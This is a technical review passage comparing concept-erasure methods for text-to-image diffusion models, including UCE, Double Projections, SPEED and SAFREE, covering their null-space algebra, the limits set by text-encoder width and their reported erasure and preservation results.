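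Deleting one direction still cut the share of videos showing gore from 74.9% to 5.3% and the share showing pornography from 44.7% to 13.4%. The share showing copyrighted material and trademarks fell only from 73.0% to 33.0%. Logos and characters from different companies have little in common, so one direction may be too few for that category.

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* presents SuPLoRA, in which the rank concerns what the edit preserves. SuPLoRA groups related targets under a parent concept, such as 30 celebrities under "person", and trains one LoRA for each group. It uses the attention loss from MACE, plus the ordinary denoising loss outside the area where the target appears.

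The update to a key or value matrix is the product AB. SuPLoRA fixes B so that its rows are perpendicular to the leading directions of the parent's embeddings, and trains only A. If a parent embedding *h* lies in the span of those directions, then Bh = 0, so ABh = 0 and the parent's keys and values stay the same for any A.

The researchers varied the rank while erasing celebrities, objects and sexual content. In the table, "captured" is the share of the original matrix's information that the low-rank version keeps. The parent's CLIP score is for images of concepts such as "person" and "bird".

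| Rank | Captured | Parent's CLIP score | Erased concepts still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.79% | 25.43 | 5.78% |
| 3 | 98.01% | 26.10 | 5.72% |
| 5 | 98.53% | 26.21 | 5.83% |
| 7 | 98.75% | 26.18 | 6.67% |
| 9 | 98.85% | 26.20 | 6.66% |

The parents scored 25.19 with an ordinary LoRA, which has no protection, so a rank of 1 preserved them only slightly better. Most of the improvement came between ranks 1 and 3. Erasure hardly depended on the rank, so the table doesn't show how many directions to delete for a celebrity or a bird.

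The paper uses the same symbol for the number of parent directions and the rank of the LoRA, which makes the result harder to interpret. If B were perpendicular to everything in the parent's embeddings, adding rows to it would not affect the parent. The higher scores therefore probably come from protecting more of the parent's directions. Raising the rank from 5 to 9 increased stored parameters by 60% without improving the parent's score.

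## How can the edit spare the concepts that should stay?

SuPLoRA spares a parent concept by allowing only updates that don't respond to it. Many other methods protect a list of retained concepts and compute the edit directly, without training. Some penalize changes to these concepts, and others rule such changes out.

### Why a best fit still moves retained concepts

UCE, published in 2024, uses a penalty. It replaces the original key or value matrix W₀ with the matrix W that minimizes

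Σ_i ‖Wc_i − W₀c_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖Wc_j − W₀c_j‖²

The first sum runs over the targets c_i and pulls each one towards the output of its anchor c_i*. The second runs over the retained concepts c_j and pulls each one towards its old output. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = (Σ_i W₀c_i*c_iᵀ + Σ_j W₀c_jc_jᵀ) N⁻¹,  where N = Σ_i c_ic_iᵀ + Σ_j c_jc_jᵀ

With a single target c, it reduces to

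W = W₀ + W₀(c* − c)cᵀN⁻¹

So the edit shifts the output for any embedding e by the same vector, W₀(c* − c), multiplied by the number cᵀN⁻¹e. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove a lower limit on the damage. If a retained embedding p satisfies

cᵀN⁻¹p ≥ λ cᵀN⁻¹c

for some λ above zero, then p's output shifts at least λ times as far as the target's own. They compare UCE to fitting a line through scattered points, which keeps the total error small but needn't pass through any particular point.

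For example, let the target be c = (1, 0) and the retained embeddings p = (0.6, 0.8) and q = (0, 1). The multipliers are 0.82 for the target, 0.30 for p and −0.24 for q. The target moves 82% of the way to its anchor, and p moves 37% as far as the target.

Correlation between targets and retained concepts, which Zhang and colleagues blame, isn't enough on its own to make erasure and preservation conflict. Without q, the multipliers in the example are exactly 1 for the target and 0 for p, even though the cosine between the two is still 0.6. In two dimensions, a matrix can meet separate requirements for two embeddings that aren't parallel. Requirements can conflict only when some embeddings are linear combinations of others, which always happens when there are more embeddings than dimensions.

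A short retain set in a space of 768 dimensions should therefore cause little conflict. But a set that short leaves N without an inverse, so the program has to add something to N, such as a small multiple of the identity matrix. This addition penalizes changes in every direction, which brings the conflict back. In the example without q, adding 0.1 times the identity means that p moves 8% of the way to the target.

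### Ruling the change out

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Double Projections, replaces the penalty with a condition. If the columns of C_pres are the retained embeddings, the change ΔW has to satisfy

ΔW C_pres = 0

Let the columns of U₂ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space of the retain set. Then every permitted change has the form ΔW = ZU₂ᵀ for some matrix Z. The edit should also give the target its anchor's output, so (W₀ + ΔW)c = W₀c*. With x = U₂ᵀc and b = W₀(c* − c), this becomes Zx = b. The smallest solution is Z = bxᵀ/(x·x), which gives

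ΔW = W₀(c* − c)xᵀU₂ᵀ / (x·x)

The vector n = U₂x is the part of the target that is perpendicular to every retained embedding. In terms of n, the update is

ΔW = W₀(c* − c)nᵀ / (n·n)

This is the rank-one replacement edit from earlier, except that the change now depends on an input's component along n instead of along c. Multiplying ΔW by c gives exactly W₀(c* − c), because n·c = n·n. Multiplying it by a retained embedding gives zero.

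The condition protects only the concepts on the list, and it can make the edit shift other concepts more. In the example, protecting p alone gives n = (0.64, −0.48). Without the condition, the smallest replacement edit would shift p by 60% of the target's shift and leave q unchanged. With the condition, p is unchanged, but q, which is not on the list, shifts by 75% of the target's shift in the opposite direction.

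The edit also grows as the target gets closer to the retained concepts. For embeddings of length one, a single retained concept with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the target makes ΔW 1.25 times as large as an unconstrained edit, and a similarity of 0.99 makes it seven times as large.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by erasing ten object classes one at a time. They used the same anchors for UCE, such as "box" for "cassette player". They then used an image classifier to check for the erased class and the nine others. The table also includes ESD, the fine-tuning method Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023.

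| | Stable Diffusion 1.4: erased class recognised | Stable Diffusion 1.4: drop on other classes | FLUX: erased class recognised | FLUX: drop on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.9% | – | 90.6% | – |
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points | – | – |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

The paper's text compares a drop of 0.6 on FLUX with 23.9 for UCE, but 23.9 is UCE's erasure result. The comparable drop for UCE is 2.2.

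UCE's erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is better than its average of 7.8% over ten classes suggests. That average comes mostly from golf balls (56%) and cassette players (12%). On the other eight classes UCE averages 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for Double Projections. This happens because UCE's official code edits only the last token of a name. The prompt "golf ball" then works like something such as "golf sphere" and still produces a golf ball.

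When the researchers edited every token of one name instead, recognition fell from 12% to 2% and the loss on other classes shrank from 20.8 points to 16.2. They attribute these figures to golf balls, but the starting values are those for cassette players. Double Projections lost only 3.3 points for cassette players, so the token problem doesn't explain its advantage in preservation.

Erasing cassette players from FLUX lowered recognition of seven other classes by an average of 4.4 points with UCE and 0.4 with Double Projections. Loudspeakers, the class closest to cassette players, became slightly easier to recognise. The paper presents this as a test of concepts outside the retain set, but its description suggests that the set included loudspeakers. If it included all seven classes, the test doesn't show that the edit spares unlisted concepts.

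These comparisons did not use the first of the two projections, which builds the anchor from several safe concepts, because each target had a single anchor. The researchers tested that projection on one class, churches. When they erased churches from FLUX with "factory" as the anchor, the classifier still detected a church in 12% of images. Building the anchor from both "tower" and "factory" lowered this to 3%.

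### Why some damage remains

If ΔW C_pres is exactly zero, the edit doesn't change the layer's output for the vectors in the retain set. Real prompts produce slightly different vectors, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 still lost 2.4 points on the other nine classes.

Zhang and colleagues give two causes. First, the encoder adds a positional embedding, a vector that depends on the token's place in the prompt, to each token. If the retain set contains c and the network receives c + q, the edit changes the output by ΔWq, which is generally not zero. Second, self-attention gives "church" in "an image of a church" a different vector from "church" alone.

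The formula c + q simplifies what happens in Stable Diffusion. CLIP adds the positional embedding at its input, and the edited matrices receive the output of the whole encoder, so a simple sum can't separate the two causes. A retained concept still has as many vectors as contexts, and listing one vector doesn't protect the others.

On FLUX, the researchers edited the embedding layer instead. They say this layer comes before the positional embeddings and self-attention, so the edited matrix receives the same vectors that are in the retain set. A prompt containing only protected words would then produce exactly the same output as before. The smaller drop on FLUX fits this explanation, but FLUX is also a different model, and UCE also did less damage there. Testing each edit location separately in the same model would distinguish the effect of the location from that of the model.

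Another remedy is to add many phrasings of each retained concept to the list. Each independent vector removes one dimension from the null space, so protection for a long list is usually approximate. Double Projections can limit protection to the *k* leading singular directions of the retain set. The shift in a retained concept's output is then at most the size of Z times the first singular value left out. A smaller *k* leaves more room for erasure but weakens this guarantee.

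### Choosing a limit for each layer

HOSE, the null-space method by Wei and colleagues, sets different limits for different layers. In each layer, it divides each eigenvalue of the retain set by the largest one and allows edits along the corresponding direction if the result is below the limit. For harmful content, the limit is 5% in the first five cross-attention layers, 6% in the sixth, 20% in most of the later ones, and 5% again in the last four.

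The argument for stricter limits in early layers is that an error there passes through more of the network. When the researchers added the same amount of noise to the cross-attention layers one at a time, noise in early layers changed the final latent more. They then erased nudity and violence together and compared limits that vary by layer with uniform ones. The table gives the number of exposed body parts a detector found and the FID on everyday captions (lower is better for both).

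| Limit | Body parts detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 560 | 32.57 |
| 5% in every layer | 178 | 31.26 |
| 20% in every layer | 54 | 40.28 |
| Layered (HOSE) | 116 | 34.87 |

HOSE achieves better image quality but erases much less than the loose uniform limit, which left fewer than half as many detections. HOSE's 116 detections are exactly halfway between the counts for the two uniform settings, and linear interpolation gives an FID of 35.77 at that point. HOSE's FID is only 0.9 better, so a uniform limit of, say, 10% might have done as well, but Wei and colleagues don't report one. Two further rows in their comparison, meant to show HOSE without its components, repeat the results of UCE and of another null-space method, SPEED, so they don't isolate the effect of the layers either.

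Erasing objects gave mixed results. Erasing parachutes lowered their detection rate by 97 points, but erasing cassette players lowered theirs by only 56. Erasing tench, a fish, lowered its own rate by 64 points and the rates for churches and cassette players by 11. Preparing the null spaces takes about three hours, and after that each edit takes five seconds.

### Protecting the closest neighbours

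The concepts most similar to the target need protection most and are the hardest to protect, because an edit that preserves everything they share with the target has little left to erase.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, correct the direction that AdaVD removes from the values in cross-attention. AdaVD uses the target's own value, *t*. Their method, CARE, collects the values of a few retained concepts, six by default, as the rows of a matrix B and computes

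d = S⁻¹t,  where S = BᵀB/M + γI

Here M is the number of retained concepts. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the parts of *t* that lie along directions the retained concepts use heavily. The program then removes the component along *d* instead of along *t*, with the same gate as AdaVD.

Suppose that *t* = (1, 1), the only retained value is *b* = (1, 0) and γ is 0.5. Then *d* is (0.67, 2), which is closer to perpendicular to *b* than *t* is. At full strength, AdaVD would change *b* by (0.5, 0.5), while CARE would change it by only (0.1, 0.3). But AdaVD would reduce the target's value to zero, and CARE would leave (0.6, −0.2), mostly the part it shared with *b*. With a very large γ, *d* points the same way as *t* and CARE becomes AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, *d* becomes perpendicular to every retained value, which gives the same protection as a null-space constraint.

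CARE erased Bruce Lee more strongly than AdaVD did, with a CLIP score of 18.4 compared with 20.7 (lower is stronger). It also changed pictures of Tom Cruise less. Their FID relative to the unedited model's pictures was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD. CARE did better on most of the other single-target tests too, including those on painters, where AdaVD was already precise.

The drawback was weaker erasure of Mickey Mouse when the researchers erased him and Snoopy together. Mickey's CLIP score, which is higher when more of the character remains, was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD and 26.6 for the unedited model.

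Erasure changes abruptly with γ, although Upman and colleagues describe γ as a dial between erasure and preservation. At γ = 0.1, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 30.0, almost the same as without any edit. At 0.2 it was 17.2, and raising γ further to 1 barely changed it. Preservation worsened gradually, with the FID for Tom Cruise rising from 4.4 to 10.1 over the same range. The best setting is therefore just above the point where erasure fails, which a developer would have to find by testing.

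The bank of retained concepts also can't simply consist of the target's nearest neighbours. When the bank held concepts closely related to Bruce Lee, his erasure was weaker, with the CLIP score rising from 17.2 to 22.9, and the FID for Tom Cruise rose from 6.5 to 10.0.

In *Co-Occurring Associated REtained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim et al. (2026) use the abbreviation CARE in a second sense, for harmless concepts that tend to appear in the same pictures as the target. Their method, ReCARE, extracts a vocabulary of these concepts from images of the target and protects them during training. Because these concepts needn't resemble the target, a search for similar embeddings could miss them.

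*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* does search for similar embeddings. From a large pool of names, such as Wikipedia titles, its method, NLCE, takes those closest to the target, drops abstract and obscure ones, and ranks the rest by visual similarity according to CLIP. It then applies

P = I − βP_F + ρP_N P_F

where P_F is a softened projection onto the target's directions and P_N one onto the neighbours' directions. The second term removes the target's component, and the third puts back the part of it that the neighbours share.

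Suppose there is one target direction *u* and one neighbour direction *m*, the cosine between them is 0.8, and both strengths are set to 1. Plain projection would cut the neighbour's component along *m* from 1 to 0.36. The third term restores it to 1, but also raises the target's component along *u* from 0 to 0.64.

NLCE therefore needs two more stages to handle what remains of the target concept. At each denoising step, it runs the network once to find where the image attends to tokens that still carry the target. In a second run, it weakens that attention, then sets image features to zero wherever the signal exceeds a threshold.

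The hardest test erased ten dog breeds at once. These percentages come from a classifier trained on dog breeds. The unedited model is at 100% for both groups.

| Method | Erased breeds recognised | Other breeds recognised |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| UCE | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| AdaVD | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| GLoCE | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| NLCE | 26.8 | 91.9 |

MACE and UCE erased the ten target dog breeds, but the model also lost the ability to generate nearly all the others. NLCE preserved the others, but more than a quarter of its images for the erased breeds still showed the correct breed. That failure rate may be acceptable for dog breeds, but it would not be if a person had asked to be removed from the model.

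Some of NLCE's precision probably comes from how it selects which prompts to edit rather than from its formula. When there are several targets, the program applies each target's operator only if the prompt mentions that target or something close to it, so prompts for other breeds may often go unedited. This would explain why other breeds did better after ten erasures (91.9%) than after erasing only the Chesapeake Bay retriever (79.1%).

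### Rotating the weights

UCE and Double Projections both add a matrix to the weights. Sun and colleagues multiply the weights by a matrix P instead, with PᵀP = I. Such a matrix can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves the length of every column of W and all the angles between columns. Their test on pictures of a cat, described earlier, suggested that image quality depends on those angles. The basic version minimizes

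‖PWC₁ − WC*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖²

where C₁, C* and C₀ hold the embeddings of the targets, their anchors and the retained concepts. This is a Procrustes problem, the task of turning one set of points to match another as closely as possible. The solution comes from the matrix

M = W(C*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)Wᵀ

If SVD factors M as UΣVᵀ, the best P is UVᵀ.

Unlike an additive edit, a rotation can't send two different values to the same place, so if Snoopy's value lands exactly on the old value for "dog", the value for "dog" has to move. The formula is a compromise between replacing the erased concept and preserving the retained ones, which it protects with a penalty, as UCE does.

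With many targets, the requirements on individual vectors also conflict with one another. The final method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure, therefore requires only that the targets' subspace turn away from directions perpendicular to the anchors' subspace. It still protects retained concepts one vector at a time, including the token embeddings of 30,000 everyday captions.

Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from a model and checked 100 others that were meant to stay. After their edit, a face detector still recognised 3.4% of the erased celebrities, compared with 58.7% for UCE and 8.0% for MACE. It recognised 94.4% of the others, compared with 76.8% for UCE, 91.6% for MACE and 97.5% for the unedited model. Matching individual vectors instead of subspaces raised recognition of the erased celebrities to 7.6% and lowered recognition of the others to 91.4%. Leaving out the everyday captions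 hardly affected recognition of the others but worsened FID from 18.3 to 22.8, so the captions mainly protect general image quality.

These results are strong, but they aren't strong evidence that rotation itself is responsible. SPEED, which adds a matrix confined to a null space, left 5.2% of the erased people and kept 92.7% of the others, with almost the same FID. The looser target also has the drawback mentioned earlier, that an erased concept may not become its anchor.

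### Moving the target only a short way

An edit also does less damage if the target doesn't have to move far. *SuMa* therefore uses textual inversion to look for a reference subspace close to the target's. Early in training, a pseudo-word for Grumpy Cat, a particular cat, produces cats in general. *SuMa* takes the finished pseudo-word as a target direction and the version from step 50 of 500 as a reference direction. It then erases the pseudo-word from the model and repeats the search to find more pairs. For R2D2, the distance from the finished pseudo-word was 0.64 for the early version and 1.23 for the ordinary general term.

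Training then adjusts the key and value matrices. The first loss term pushes the target directions to produce only the part of their old output that lies in the reference subspace. The second keeps the outputs of the reference directions in that subspace, and the third is the loss that Kumari and colleagues use to replace a target with its anchor.

The researchers attacked the edited models with new pseudo-words, learned from images they hadn't used for the edit. For three object classes, the attack succeeded 12% of the time against *SuMa*, 78% against Kumari and colleagues' method and 5% against STEREO, which was built to resist such attacks. FID on everyday captions was 18.3 for *SuMa*, 19.3 for Kumari and colleagues' method and 27.3 for STEREO. *SuMa* therefore erases concepts slightly less thoroughly than STEREO but avoids most of STEREO's damage to everyday images.

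The results depended heavily on how far the target moved. Taking references from step 70 instead of step 50 improved FID for the object classes to 17.3, but the attack succeeded 56% of the time because the reference was still too similar to the target. Protecting the reference subspace weakened the erasure less. For celebrities, it improved FID from 20.3 to 17.9 and raised the attack's success rate from 6% to 9%.

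*SuMa* takes many rounds of textual inversion to prepare, and it works less well on sexual content than on narrow targets such as one character. Its main comparison measures damage only on everyday captions, so it doesn't test whether the edit that removes Grumpy Cat spares other cats. Checking that would require a test like the one on dog breeds.

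## How does the width of the text encoder limit the method?

For each retained concept that an edit leaves exactly unchanged, the edit has one fewer direction available for erasure. The embedding width determines the total number of directions, and most newer generators have wider embeddings than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Generator | Text encoders | Width of a token's vector | Width of the pooled vector |
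|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L | 768 | none |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 1,024 | none |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 768 + 1,280 = 2,048 | 1,280 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | The same two and T5-XXL | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| FLUX | T5-XXL, with CLIP ViT-L for the pooled vector | 4,096 | 768 |

OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and the ViT labels give the size of the image network trained alongside each text encoder. The pooled vector summarises the whole prompt. SDXL uses the same ViT-L text encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), and adds a larger one. At each token position, SDXL joins the two encoders' vectors end to end, which gives the 2,048 coordinates that *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) lists.

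### Counting the free directions

A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* independent directions. As the previous section showed, an edit that leaves the retained embeddings exactly unchanged has to work inside their null space, whose dimension is

d − rank(C_pres)

Keeping 768 independent vectors fixed leaves no directions free to edit at a width of 768, while 1,280 remain at a width of 2,048. Targets also use up directions, so an edit that must send *m* independent targets to freely chosen anchors and keep *n* independent retained vectors fixed can generally meet every condition only if m + n ≤ d, where *d* is the encoder's width.

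*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses retain sets large enough for this to matter. One contains 1,352 fictional characters whose Wikipedia pages had at least 500,000 views between 2020 and 2023. Another contains 1,734 artistic styles, and a third contains 100 celebrities. The table gives the number of free directions each list would leave if it had one vector per concept and as many independent vectors as possible.

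| Width | 100 celebrities | 1,352 characters | 1,734 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 668 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 924 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 1,948 | 696 | 314 |
| 4,096 | 3,996 | 2,744 | 2,362 |

A wider encoder allows a longer list of retained concepts, but each concept has a different vector in every context. Protecting three independent vectors for each of the 1,734 styles would fill even a 4,096-dimensional space.

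Unrelated vectors also overlap less in a wider text encoder. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√d. That is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.022 at 2,048. Deleting 100 random directions would remove 13% of a vector's squared length at 768 and 4.9% at 2,048.

These limits apply to methods that edit the embedding or the input side of the key and value matrices. AdaVD works on the values instead, and their length depends on the image network. Values have 320 to 1,280 coordinates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 640 or 1,280 in SDXL, so SDXL's wider text encoder gives AdaVD little extra room.

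### Why real embeddings leave less room

Real embeddings are far from random. Wang and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.65 between Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, which is 18 times the typical value for random directions at a width of 768.

Suppose that a target and *n* retained concepts all have length one and that every pair has a cosine of ρ. The share of the target's squared length that lies in the null space is then

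1 − nρ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 retained concepts and ρ = 0.65, this share is 35%. For random vectors, it would be about 87% at a width of 768 and 95% at 2,048. The 35% doesn't depend on the width, because the overlap comes from what the concepts have in common.

Crowding can be more severe than this when the embeddings all lie close to a plane. For example, if the retained vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the target is (0.6, 0.8, 0.01), the null space is the third axis, where the target's component is only 0.01. An edit that uses this component has to be 100 times as large as an unconstrained one to change the target's output by the same amount. If another phrasing of a retained concept has the vector (1, 0, 0.005), the edit shifts its output half as far as the target's.

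Adding a fourth coordinate that is zero for every prompt would enlarge the null space but wouldn't help, because the target has no component along that coordinate. Stable Diffusion 3 has 2,048 such coordinates out of 4,096 for CLIP tokens, because it pads the vectors from its two CLIP encoders with zeros to match T5's width.

Skierś and colleagues report a related concentration in the image network, where large generators respond mainly to changes of a word's vector within the subspaces that their gradient method recovers. In their small artificial model, the embedding had 64 coordinates, but the variations of each shape filled an estimated three to eight dimensions. They built that model with only a few attributes, so the result confirms that the method can detect a small subspace but doesn't show that real concepts occupy one.

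### How SPEED makes room

Rank saturation occurs when the retain set spans the whole embedding space, leaving no exact null space. A null-space method must then treat directions that the retained concepts use only a little as if they were free. SPEED, by Li and colleagues, does this with the eigenvalue cutoff described earlier, which is 0.1 for edits with a few targets and 0.0001 for the celebrity test.

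The style experiment gives indirect evidence that real embeddings are more crowded than random vectors. For 1,734 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the eigenvalues would lie between about 0.25 and 6.3, all above the cutoff of 0.1. CLIP's token vectors are longer than unit length, which would raise the eigenvalues further. Yet a version of the method that used the whole list still weakened Van Gogh's style, so some directions must have had eigenvalues below the cutoff.

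SPEED shortens the retain set before it computes the null space. It first works out an edit that only erases, with no protection, and measures how far this edit would move each retained concept:

shift(c₀) = ‖Δ_erase c₀‖²

The method keeps only the concepts that the edit would shift more than average, since those it would barely shift take up dimensions without needing much protection. Keeping half of the 1,734 styles would leave 867, which is still more than the encoder's 768 dimensions. But a few strongly affected concepts can raise the average so that fewer than half exceed it.

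With a single target *c* and anchor *c\**, the erase-only edit is

Δ_erase = W(c* − c)cᵀ / (1 + c·c)

so the shift of c₀ is proportional to (c·c₀)². In this case the filter simply ranks concepts by their overlap with the target. This explains why filtering by cosine similarity instead worked almost as well, with an average FID of 30.8 on other styles compared with 29.4. With several targets, SPEED's measure has the advantage of combining all of them in one number.

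SPEED next makes ten variations of each concept that passed the filter. It adds noise only along the direction that the value matrix W shrinks most, so each variation produces nearly the same value as the original. Random noise would produce many meaningless vectors, each of which could take up another dimension. SPEED then filters the variations in the same way as the original concepts.

SPEED requires the outputs for the start marker and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, because a change to either would affect every image.

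Li and colleagues tested these parts by erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID for other styles compares pictures from before and after the edit, averaged over Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio. Lower is better in every column.

| Version | Van Gogh: CLIP score | Other styles: FID | Everyday captions: FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.75 | – | – |
| Null space of the whole list | 27.20 | 50.43 | 26.33 |
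| With start marker and empty prompt fixed | 27.20 | 48.17 | 24.95 |
| With filtering as well | 26.68 | 38.02 | 20.57 |
| With filtering and random variations | 26.30 | 32.62 | 20.99 |
| With filtering and directed variations (SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.35 | 20.36 |

Filtering the list of protected styles brought the largest single improvement. With a shorter list, the edit spared other styles better and also erased more strongly, as one would expect if the full list had left too little room. The null-space method spared other styles less well than UCE until Li and colleagues shortened the list. UCE, which only penalizes changes, had an average FID of 44.5 on the same four styles, but it also erased less, with a CLIP score of 28.10 for Van Gogh.

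The benefit of the variations is harder to explain, because at the standard setting they all lie along one extra direction, so twenty of them add the same single dimension as ten. This counts against the explanations given by Li and colleagues, who attribute the benefit to broader coverage of retained concepts and the worse results with 20 variations per concept to rank saturation.

The variations may also help by effectively lowering the eigenvalue cutoff. Adding ten near-copies of every concept multiplies most eigenvalues by up to 11, which lifts more directions above the cutoff of 0.1 and so protects them. Running SPEED without variations and with a cutoff of about 0.01 would test this.

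### Erasing 100 celebrities

In SPEED's largest test, Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 or 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with "person" as the anchor, and protected another 100. They then ran a face detector on each picture to identify the person. The table shows the percentage it identified correctly and the time each method took to erase 100 celebrities.

| Method | Retained, after erasing 10 | Retained, after erasing 50 | Retained, after erasing 100 | Erased, after erasing 100 | Time |
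|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.66 | 89.66 | 89.66 | 90.18 | – |
| SPEED | 89.09 | 88.48 | 85.54 | 5.87 | 5 seconds |
| MACE | 87.73 | 84.31 | 80.20 | 4.80 | 29 minutes |
| UCE | 71.19 | 31.94 | 20.92 | 0.00 | 2 seconds |

SPEED protected the retained celebrities best and was about 350 times as fast as MACE, which erased slightly more. UCE's perfect erasure is misleading because the edit damaged the model's images in general. Its FID on everyday captions rose to 185, compared with 45 for SPEED.

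In Sun and colleagues' test, UCE preserved far more of the retained celebrities but also left more than half of the targets recognisable. Its results evidently depend heavily on how researchers balance erasure against preservation. SPEED kept more of the retained celebrities than MACE in both studies.

The celebrity test provides little evidence about the limit that width imposes. Its 100 targets and 100 retained names need only about 200 of the 768 dimensions. Protecting all 100 retained names would still leave room for up to 668 independent targets. A lack of dimensions therefore can't explain why UCE collapsed, or why SPEED lost four points on people it was explicitly protecting.

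SPEED's loss probably occurs because a concept's vector changes with the surrounding words in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues blame the same effect for the remaining damage in their own method. The null space protects the listed vector for "Bruce Lee" but not the slightly different one in "a sketch of Bruce Lee". Each additional target adds to the edit, which can increase the effect of these small differences.

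### What SDXL changes besides width

In SDXL, each key or value matrix has two blocks of columns, one for each encoder. If e_L and e_G are the vectors from ViT-L and ViT-bigG, a token's value is

V = W_L e_L + W_G e_G

An edit that removes the target only from e_L leaves W_G e_G unchanged, so the larger encoder can still supply the concept. The two blocks are separate inputs. For example, *HyFL-CLIP* (2026), a method for helping CLIP understand long captions, changes only the ViT-L coordinates.

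A single direction across all 2,048 coordinates doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose each encoder has one concept direction, and a training prompt has a component of 1 along each. The joint direction is (0.71, 0.71), and projecting it out removes the concept from that prompt. But a paraphrase might have a large component in ViT-L and a small one in ViT-bigG, such as (1, 0.2), and the same projection would leave (0.4, −0.4). Deleting each encoder's direction separately would remove both components, but it raises the rank from one to two. An edit on Stable Diffusion 1.x is therefore not equivalent to an edit of the same rank on SDXL.

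Directions learned for one encoder also can't be reused in another. A direction with 768 coordinates doesn't fit a vector with 1,280, and even encoders of the same width can represent a concept along different axes if they were trained separately. This is because CLIP training depends on the angles between text and image vectors, which don't change when both spaces are rotated together. Even the ViT-L encoder that SDXL shares with Stable Diffusion 1.x needs new directions, because SDXL takes its vectors from the second-to-last layer instead of the last.

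The pooled vector gives the concept another route into the image. *HyFL-CLIP* notes that SDXL takes this vector from ViT-bigG. SDXL transforms it and adds the result to the signal that encodes the denoising step for the image network, which bypasses the cross-attention layers. So editing the key and value matrices in those layers can't remove a concept from the pooled vector. Filtering the token vectors can't either, unless the filter also handles the pooled vector.

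The best evidence on whether the pooled vector carries enough of a concept to matter comes from FLUX, which uses CLIP only for that vector. Skierś and colleagues describe FLUX's text input as CLIP and T5 embeddings joined together, but T5-XXL's vectors already fill all 4,096 coordinates. When Lee, Kim and Hwang replaced FLUX's CLIP encoder with their edited one, the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack fell by more than half, and the change could only have worked through the pooled vector. SDXL uses its pooled vector differently, so the effect there may be larger or smaller. Giving an edited SDXL the pooled vector of an empty prompt would be a simple way to measure it.

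### Results on wider encoders

Several methods work on SDXL with few changes. AdaVD computes the target's embedding with both of SDXL's encoders and removes the target's value in every cross-attention layer, as it does in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wang and colleagues show that this removes Snoopy from images made with long prompts and keeps the backgrounds. Li and colleagues use SPEED on SDXL to turn Wonder Woman into an ordinary woman and Superman into Batman. *CE-SDWV* reports removing targets from SDXL, from a generator with only the ViT-H encoder, and from another with three encoders, each time by changing only the text embeddings.

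SAFREE has been tested more systematically. Its projection formulas work for vectors of any length, and Yoon and colleagues applied it to SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 without training. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that produced nudity.

| Attack | SD 1.4: unedited | SD 1.4: SAFREE | SDXL: unedited | SDXL: SAFREE | SD 3: unedited | SD 3: SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 98.7 | 38.4 | 70.9 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 27.1 |
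| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1 | 11.4 | 53.2 | 24.1 | 64.6 | 43.0 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7 | 58.5 | 50.1 | 16.9 | 52.8 | 16.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 28.2 | 34.5 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| Average | 86.8 | 34.1 | 52.2 | 23.5 | 62.2 | 29.2 |

On average, SAFREE reduced the attacks' success rate by 61% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 55% on SDXL and 53% on Stable Diffusion 3. SDXL's images matched their prompts about as well as before, with a score of 27.84 compared with 27.82. SAFREE therefore remains useful at larger widths, but the test is easier there. Researchers developed these attacks mainly against Stable Diffusion 1.x and its CLIP encoder, which is probably why fewer succeed on the newer models even without a defence. Prompts optimized against both of SDXL's encoders would be a stricter test.

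Methods that edit the weights directly did worse. Novello and Tonello (*EMPTY SPACE*, 2026) erased Van Gogh from SDXL, then used CLIP to check images for his style and Picasso's. "Recognised" is the percentage of images that CLIP still assigned to each style.

| Method | Van Gogh: CLIP score | Van Gogh: recognised | Picasso: CLIP score | Picasso: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.81 | 100 | 34.06 | 100 |
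| UCE | 33.56 | 86 | 33.68 | 98 |
| SPEED | 33.49 | 92 | 33.67 | 100 |
| SAFREE | 31.81 | 78 | 31.69 | 98 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 31.29 | 76 | 31.49 | 82 |
| SPACE | 30.00 | 72 | 27.85 | 58 |

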